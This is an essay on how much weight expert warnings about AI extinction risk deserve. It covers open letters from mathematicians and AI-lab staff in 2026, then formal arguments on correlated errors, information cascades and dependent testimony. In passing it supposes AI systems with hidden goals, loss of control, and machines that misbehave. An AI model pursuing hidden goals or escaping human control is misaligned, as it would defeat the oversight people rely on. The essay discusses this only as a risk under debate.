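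Even mathematicians whom no company pays have interests that could make a warning about AI more attractive to sign. AI threatened their students' careers and their own reasons for doing research, and many of them were angry about how the companies treated earlier work. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) discloses that OpenAI has never paid him but has given him early access to some of its models, usually a few days before release. He also runs a group in Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems in a more human way, and the success of language models removed one of the main motivations for its work. He is hard to classify by his ties because they could give him a motive to praise the models or to resent them.

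### The step from theorems to extinction

In Kovalenko's summary, the signatories argue that AI models have reached the level of leading mathematicians in many parts of the subject and may well surpass people soon. They see this rapid progress as a reason to take seriously the risks in other areas, including cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They warn that if society waits until the danger is obvious to everyone, it will be too late to respond. The signatories did not propose a particular form of regulation or a moratorium.

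The first step, from current progress to superhuman mathematics, is a reasonable extrapolation after the summer's results. The step to other fields is less secure. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from each result. Hacking is similar because it is clear whether a break-in has worked. A new biological weapon would be much harder to develop this way because somebody has to grow organisms in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. The mathematical results are therefore fairly good evidence about cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about biological weapons.

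In June, the Leiden Declaration had warned against this kind of inference. According to The Star, it said that AI publicity can misleadingly use particular mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning. Howlett says the AI industry believes it will convince investors that it is on the path to superintelligence by conquering mathematics. The signatories of the September letter drew much the same conclusion from the results that the companies wanted investors to draw, but found it alarming. They could still be right, because the results were far stronger by September than in June.

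Like Hinton and Bengio, the mathematicians need a further argument about goals or misuse to get from dangerous capabilities to extinction. They can follow such an argument as well as anyone, but knowing about fluid equations gives them no special insight into it. Their letter is therefore expert testimony about how fast AI is arriving, but an educated opinion about how dangerous it will be. LeCun and Jordan also had educated opinions, and they remained unworried about extinction.

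The opening of the letter does not mention extinction, though the title of Green's post refers to existential risk. Someone who expected mass unemployment and political turmoil but thought extinction was far-fetched could sincerely have expressed extreme concern about the implications for civilisation. As with the 2023 pause letter, a signature shows support for the request but not necessarily for every reason behind it.

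About 300 people crowded into the Royal Society's headquarters on 29 October for a meeting on AI and mathematics, and another 700 joined online. Luckhurst doubts that the 42 had a conference in mind when they asked for an emergency. Some of the discussion at the meeting was about recent developments in number theory.

### The Fields medallists were making a different complaint

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration about a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Because the title refers to "misalignment", people could easily mistake the declaration for part of the same alarm, but it is not about a conflict between AI systems and their makers.

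The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies rush to announce results without properly explaining the new ideas or crediting earlier work. They fear that students will lose the problems they learn from and that nobody will turn a machine's proof into something people can teach. They say the rest of humanity may face similar questions about the purpose of its work, but they make no claim about extinction.

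*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. Signing it does not by itself show that someone is worried about existential risk. Tsimerman, who had given up his research partly out of fear of extinction, did not sign. Gowers did not sign either. He agreed that mathematics was in crisis but disliked the suggestion that understanding is the right goal and problem-solving only a tool. Some mathematicians, including him, love solving problems for its own sake.

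### What the company employees signed

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for pacing the automation of AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 people signed on the first day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

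The wording helped to attract such a broad group. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised the statement for not spelling out the existential threats, because people could then support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Nate Soares complained that the wording was too soft, since "emerging risks" could mean the security failures of that summer or the end of humanity, and readers and signatories might understand it differently. Both describe the text fairly, so a signature is weak evidence of the signer's P(doom).

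John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. His reason suggests that the statement was partly meant to make existing concern visible, which it could do without changing anyone's mind.

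### Inside knowledge or worried recruits?

Employees may be more alarmed than outsiders because they see the most capable models first. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock", even after three years of testing what AI can do. His colleague Stephanie Chan said the technology kept surprising her no matter how often she updated her predictions. thezvi reports that Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

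These comments are good evidence that some insiders changed their expectations, but they are mostly about speed, and outsiders can't check them against the unreleased models. People who wrote comments may also have been more surprised than those who only added their names.

Inside knowledge does not explain the pattern of signatures very well. On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn, and thezvi published the results.

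| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, although OpenAI's models were also solving famous problems that summer. If access to powerful models were the main cause, we would expect the two rates to be similar. The more likely explanation is that Anthropic has a reputation for taking these risks seriously and attracts people who already worry about them. If only one in ten of its recruits was worried on arrival, those recruits could account for all 546 signatures without anyone having changed their mind.

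There are other possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders also signed it, which may have encouraged their staff, but OpenAI's Altman was not among the prominent signatories. The employee counts include people in sales and other departments who know no more about unreleased models than the public does. thezvi also noticed that the organisers seemed to have concentrated on senior people, so the list partly reflects whom they knew and asked.

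The people who spoke out in September came from an even smaller circle. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hubinger and Amodei worked at Anthropic, and Amodei and Christiano had both previously worked at OpenAI. According to Semafor, Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential AI safety paper in 2016. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between four people who had never met. They may have reached similar conclusions because they had seen the same evidence, but they had also had years to persuade each other.

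### Could the companies profit from the warnings?

Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the employees' statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies had reasons to want international rules at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies in that position might prefer predictable rules they had helped to write. A slowdown that applied to everybody would also prevent rivals from overtaking them.

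This may explain why the companies endorsed the statement so readily, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry. Hubinger's reply to him would also be odd advertising. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that it was not clearly on track to have one. A warning that AI is very powerful might attract investors before a stock market listing, but an admission that the company doesn't know how to control it seems less likely to.

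The employees' statement also made at least one worried person, thezvi, more hopeful. It got more support than he had expected, and he took this as evidence that companies and governments might manage to coordinate. He had learned about people rather than machines, which is a good reason to revise an estimate of the risk of catastrophe that depends on how people will respond.

### Who changed their estimate, and who only spoke up?

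| Person | Earlier published view | Autumn 2026 | What probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | About 2% for extinction (2023) | Says he was wrong about AI's importance | Timing, and probably his estimate of the danger |
| Gowers | Sceptical in a recorded conversation (January 2025) | Takes extinction more seriously, still very uncertain | His estimate of the danger |
| Tao | Optimistic about AI as a co-author (2023) | Supports the Royal Society letter | His public position |
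| Christiano | 20% that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI (2023) | Sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon | Timing |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation (2023) | Calls for slower development | The policy he supports |
| Hubinger | Worked on AI systems with hidden goals (2019) | Over 10% for extinction within a decade | How openly he says it |
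| Coxon | None that is well known | Resigns and accuses the companies of gambling with people's lives | His willingness to take part |

Christiano's earlier figures already implied a grave danger once powerful AI existed, so the main news in his September warning was that he thought such AI might be close. Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. On 4 June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned, his company also called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios.

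Hubinger's statement was a reply to Coxon, though Stanciuc describes it as unprompted. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", which sounds like somebody explaining a long-held view to people who hadn't believed it. The statement surprised millions of readers, but for him it may have been an ordinary opinion that he had seldom needed to defend to such a large audience.

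It is hard to tell what changed for Coxon, because other people usually see only a resignation and not the process that led to it. He may have become more frightened during his three years in the industry, or been equally frightened throughout and become less willing to live with it.

Aaronson and Gowers, whose views on the danger itself changed most clearly, did not work for AI companies at the time. Company insiders mostly changed their views on timing, their policies or their public statements. We might expect this if people who were already worried had gone to work at these companies, because they had less room to become more worried.

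### Records that could separate the explanations

Dated private forecasts would help most in telling the causes apart, if companies had asked every employee for a probability of catastrophe on their first day and every month afterwards. Someone who wrote 30% on their first day and 30% ever since was worried before they arrived. Someone who went from 5% to 15% in the week they first used an unreleased model was probably reacting to what they saw. A jump on 9 September, by someone with no new access to anything, would suggest that Coxon and Hubinger had influenced them. An employee who signed a warning while privately writing 0.1% might be thinking of the company's interests, or of a different risk.

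Companies also keep records of who had access to which models. They could compare employees who tested a powerful model early with similar colleagues who had to wait, if both groups had recorded their estimates beforehand.

Drafts and emails might be enough to show what prompted the mathematicians. If a draft of the letter to Nurse existed before the evening of 8 September, Coxon's resignation can't have inspired it. The times when several hundred others signed could show whether support came steadily or in bursts after particular announcements, though people often sign something because a friend has just sent it to them.

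A comparison group would help too. Suppose a survey had found that the share of mathematicians seriously worried about extinction rose from 30% in August to 50% in October, while the share of historians rose from 30% to 45%. Historians read the same news but couldn't judge the proofs for themselves. Most of the mathematicians' 20-point rise would then be due to something that affected both professions, and at most about 5 points to their understanding of mathematics. The November survey of AI researchers can't provide this comparison, because nobody knows what the same people would have answered in August. Repeating the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in May and June would be more useful.

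The January 2025 recording of Gowers is already a good record. It would show which objections he raised and how confident he sounded, without relying on his memory, which his friends, the news or a book could have changed since.

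## How much weight expert agreement deserves

The letter to the president of the Royal Society started with 42 signatures, and about 500 other mathematicians had endorsed it by November 2026. Those endorsements should add a lot to a reader's worry if the mathematicians each studied the question and reached the same answer, but very little if they signed because 42 eminent colleagues had.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

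In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described conditions under which a majority is more reliable than a single person. If each person voting on a yes-or-no question has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

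A larger group magnifies bad judgement in the same way. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

We can't check whether AI researchers' judgement about extinction is better than chance, and a good record wouldn't be enough to show that it is. Someone who always says that a new technology won't destroy humanity has been right every time so far, but they would say the same about one that was going to. A later version of Condorcet's jury theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, requires voters to be more likely right than wrong both when the true answer is yes and when it is no. This condition excludes people who always predict safety as well as people who always predict disaster.

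Voting is also a poor way to summarize estimates of a risk. If every researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, they would all vote that it won't happen, and the result wouldn't show that they all think it might.

### What shared mistakes do to a large group

Experts' opinions may not be independent even if the experts never copy each other. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing each other's votes, but they may still have heard the same misleading witness. AI researchers have used the same chatbots, learned from the same textbooks and read the same news, so if one of them has misjudged the danger, others have probably misjudged it in the same direction.

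If n equally accurate experts each estimate some quantity, and the average correlation between their errors is r, then the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of n/(1+(n−1)r) independent estimates. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors, but it doesn't reduce the error that all the experts share, however many we ask.

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 1,000/100.9, or about ten.

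| Experts asked | Worth, if r = 0.01 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, enough to show what the field thinks, leaving aside bias in who replied. But if the correlation between researchers' errors is 0.1, their average estimate of the danger is no more accurate than the average of ten independent researchers. Nobody knows the true correlation, because measuring it would take many forecasts of catastrophe with known outcomes. It may well be higher than 0.1. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its tournament's forecasts of AI progress, experts and superforecasters had erred in the same direction.

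Experts who are usually right will usually agree, so agreement alone is not a sign of shared error. If two experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly five times in six and make their mistakes independently, they will give the same answer 72% of the time.

Shared evidence also limits how reliable a large group can be. Suppose the evidence about some danger is sound 80% of the time, and each expert then has a 75% chance of reading it correctly. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each expert has only a 30% chance of being right. A single expert is right 66% of the time. The majority of a huge group is right 80% of the time, and adding experts can't improve on that, because when the evidence is misleading, more experts only make a wrong majority more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate independence, and they prove a theorem with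 this more modest conclusion, that large groups are fallible but better than small ones.

### How sensible people can all follow the wrong lead

An information cascade occurs when someone who has seen what others did before them does best to follow, whatever their own information suggests (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*).

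In a simple model, researchers announce one at a time whether they think a danger is serious. Each has privately read something about it that points to the right answer two times in three. They hear the earlier announcements but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own reading.

The first researcher has nothing else to go on and announces what their own reading suggests. The second does the same, because their reading either agrees with the first or conflicts with it and leaves them torn. If both say "serious", the third researcher knows of two readings on that side and should say "serious" too, even if their own reading points the other way. The fourth realises that the third would have said "serious" regardless of their own reading, so the fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the first two announcements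 conflict, they cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

The chance that the first two people are both right is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The chance that both are wrong is 1/9, and in the remaining 4/9 of cases the process starts again. Correct cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, so the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. By the time six people have spoken, there is a 91% chance that a cascade has begun.

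Hearing 1,000 researchers say "serious" justifies only 80% confidence, though the listener may feel certain, because their agreement contains no more information than two matching readings. If 101 researchers had each written down their own reading before anyone spoke, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a new public result contradicts the consensus and is as informative as one person's reading of the evidence. The next researcher whose own reading also contradicts the consensus now has two pieces of evidence on each side, is torn, and openly disagrees. A small piece of news can therefore overturn a large agreement. The general lack of concern about AI risk before 2023 may have been partly a cascade, which would help explain why opinions moved so quickly, though some of the alarm that followed may also have been a cascade.

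Researchers can ask each other for reasons and reconsider later, so they rarely have only each other's choices to go on. Open letters come fairly close to that situation, because a signature shows what someone chose but not why. Essays such as Bengio's are much better in this respect, because readers can judge the argument for themselves.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

Shwed and Bearman's network measure can suggest that a field has stopped dividing into camps, but it can't show whether its members agree because they know something. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, approaches this question by ruling out other explanations for the agreement. A group may be right by luck, like somebody who reads the correct time from a broken watch. Something may have misled all its members. Or they may be hiding their disagreements, as leading geneticists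 did in a 1956 report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists disagreed about safe doses, but feared that physicists would take over the subject unless they presented a united front, and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

Miller argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions, each a matter of degree.

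*Social calibration* means that the members of a group share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim they agree on. The 1994 United Nations conference on population produced a consensus document partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to interpretation. The phrase "emerging risks" in the AI employees' statement also made agreement easier by being open to interpretation. P(doom) figures meet this condition poorly too, because people use them for different events.

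*Apparent consilience of evidence* means that several kinds of evidence seem to point the same way, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict them. The case for worrying about AI draws on an argument about goals, on laboratory tests and on real incidents. This support is more varied than it was in 2015, but none of the tests or incidents is clear-cut, so critics can still say that the case rests mostly on theory.

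*Social diversity* means that the people who share a consensus have different backgrounds and interests. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study. It stops looking convincing once we learn that tobacco companies paid for all the studies.

Agreement among a diverse group of experts can also be wrong, because unrelated motives can favour the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most medical researchers believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists doubted that bacteria could survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support the bacterial theory, since it meant that one course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to show that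 the consensus was wrong, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

AI researchers have no consensus on extinction risk to test against Miller's conditions, but the conditions are still useful for comparing the partial agreements that exist. The worried group now includes university professors, company employees and mathematicians without industry ties, though many of them know each other. The widespread lack of concern before 2023 hardly met the conditions any better, because most of the people who shared it built AI for a living and many had never looked closely at the argument for concern.

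### Does a follower's opinion add anything?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in his 2001 article *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and argues that a thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. He supports this with likelihood ratios. Once we know what one expert thinks, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

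Suppose an expert is three times as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't. A colleague who hears the expert's reasons agrees 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. The colleague's agreement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and the two opinions together are 4.5 times as likely. Someone who started at 50% should be 75% confident after the first opinion and about 82% after both. But if the colleague would agree 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, their agreement adds no evidence.

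David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that agreement from people who defer to others should not be dismissed too quickly. Alves and Posselt retell his example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. If several sensible people who know the forecaster's record all trust the forecast, a stranger has more reason to trust it too, because those people may be good judges of forecasters even if they can't forecast well themselves. In a 2014 review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra finds this argument persuasive for climate science, where researchers who rely on a few colleagues' results are well qualified to choose whom to rely on.

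Jennifer Lackey rejects the principle that dependent opinions never count as additional evidence. Suppose a student, Chad, copies an answer from Beth in a logic exam. His agreement is worth something if he first checks the answer, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic. If he copies blindly, Lackey thinks his opinion is worthless because he is being irrational, so no special rule about dependence is needed to explain it.

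Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example in which the agreement of millions of people counts for no more than one person's opinion. The millions tell the sex of chickens by the way they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One other person uses head movements, which are equally reliable. If that person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chicken is equally likely to be either. None of the millions copied anyone or did anything irrational, but once we know one of their answers, we know them all.

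In Barnett's view, the weight of agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it. This also explains what is right in Coady's objection. When people defer to a forecaster, we learn that they think the forecaster is reliable. If we already knew that, their agreement adds nothing. But unpredictability alone is not enough. If Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer on a six, but otherwise copies her, we can't predict his answer, yet we learn nothing about logic from it that we hadn't learned from hers.

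Barnett's test seems to me the most useful of these for judging warnings about AI, provided the surprise comes from the person's own judgement.

Anyone who knew Hubinger's earlier work could have guessed that he was worried. Aaronson's change of mind was harder to predict, so it is better evidence.

Independence can also have drawbacks for a group. In response to Goldman, Miller points out that critical discussion usually improves a conclusion, even though it makes the participants' opinions more dependent, and that large groups can divide up work no individual could do alone. A sensible compromise is for experts to record their own estimates before discussing them, as participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did.

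### Are the people who build AI experts on what it will do?

Goldman distinguishes skills, such as playing the violin, from intellectual expertise, which means having many true beliefs about a subject and being able to use them to answer new questions. Building AI takes both, but the subject its builders know does not obviously include the future of humanity.

People who build AI systems have some advantages in judging AI risk. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did. Whether training can give a system reliable goals is partly a technical question, and people who train systems should be better than most at answering it. Bengio could tell what was surprising about GPT-4, which an economist or historian might have missed.

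A catastrophe would depend partly on what companies, governments and armies did, and training neural networks teaches researchers little about that. Researchers have made bad mistakes even about their own technology. Hinton's forecast for radiology was too early, and the forecasts for mathematics in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were far too late. An engineer with a wrong idea about a network finds out when the network performs badly, but researchers get no such feedback on their forecasts of extinction.

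Goldman also allows for a weaker kind of expert, who knows the evidence and arguments in a field whether or not their conclusions are right. Many AI researchers may not be even this kind of expert on AI risk, since most of the experts in Field's survey had not heard of instrumental convergence. A philosopher who has read the safety literature could know the arguments better than a leading computer vision researcher. But many of the people who have read the most were worried to begin with.

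It makes sense to trust different people on different parts of the question. People who build AI systems deserve the most weight on what AI will soon be able to do, and people who have tried to control those systems deserve more weight on whether control is likely to work. If Marcus is right that those who predict extinction don't understand war, that is a reason to discount their view of how a conflict with machines would end, but not their view of whether the machines would misbehave.

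A reader who can't follow the technical arguments can still watch how the two sides respond to each other. Goldman suggests that an expert who keeps answering an opponent's points, and whose own points go unanswered, probably knows more. Jordan did badly by this standard when he attacked a view of the brain that Hinton doesn't hold. Quick, fluent answers are a less reliable sign of knowledge, because people can learn to sound convincing.

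### What one famous conversion is worth

A prominent researcher's change of mind is evidence of danger to the extent that it was more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Converts have one advantage over people who were always worried, because they knew the case for the other side and once accepted it. But they have also been confidently wrong about the subject, either before they changed their minds or after.

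People can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who became more worried after using GPT-4 shouldn't increase their worry by the same amount again on learning that GPT-4 also worried Bengio. His reaction adds only that a person who understands such systems very well interpreted this one the same way.

Most people give extra weight to those who speak against their own interests, with good reason. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies that nonprofits funded reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies funded, though the companies may also have tested more promising drugs. An unfavourable result from a company's own study is therefore unusual and worth noticing.

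A warning from someone with a financial interest in staying silent is stronger evidence than an independent expert's only if that interest discourages mistaken warnings more than correct ones. Suppose an independent professor would warn the public 40% of the time if a danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2. A company scientist who could lose their job for speaking out would do so 8% and 1% of the time, a ratio of 8. The scientist's warning is then much stronger evidence than the professor's, while the scientist's silence is almost no evidence at all. If the scientist's figures were 8% and 4%, their warning would be no stronger evidence than the professor's.

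Someone's interests can also be hard to identify. Hinton criticised a technology he had helped create, but he was close to retirement and about to receive much attention. LeCun's criticism of language models didn't suit Meta, so it deserves more credit for independence than his dismissal of extinction risk, which did. Sincerity doesn't make either of them right, though, since a person can give up a career over a mistaken belief.

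Alexander Guerrero (2016) asks what a layperson should think when all the experts may be biased. One option is to look for points on which people with opposing interests agree. LeCun and an OpenAI safety researcher, for example, agreed that AI labs understand cybersecurity poorly. Their agreement is still imperfect evidence, since LeCun's company competes with those labs for investors, and people with different interests can have reasons to support the same error, as happened in ulcer research.

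Press attention to converts can also mislead people about expert opinion. The real figures are unknown, but suppose that in one year 30 of a field's 1,000 senior researchers become more worried, 30 become less worried by the same amount, and 940 don't change their minds. Journalists report on 15 of the newly worried, who have resigned or issued warnings, and on one of the newly reassured. Newspaper readers will think many researchers have become more worried, even though the average opinion hasn't changed.

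Hinton has given roughly the same estimate of AI risk in interviews since 2023, and each interview can look like a new warning. Goldman compares such repetition to a rumour, which doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

### Questions to ask about a reported shift

- Did the same people change their answers, or did different people answer?
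- Did they change their minds about when powerful AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or what they are willing to say in public?
- What did they see or read just before the change, and have you already taken that evidence into account?
- Did they know what their colleagues thought before they gave their own opinion?
- Could you have guessed their view from their job, their friends or their earlier work?
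- What did they stand to gain or lose by speaking, and would that have stopped them if they were wrong?
- Does their expertise cover the part of the question on which they changed their minds?
- How many comparable people looked at the same evidence and stayed where they were, or moved the other way?
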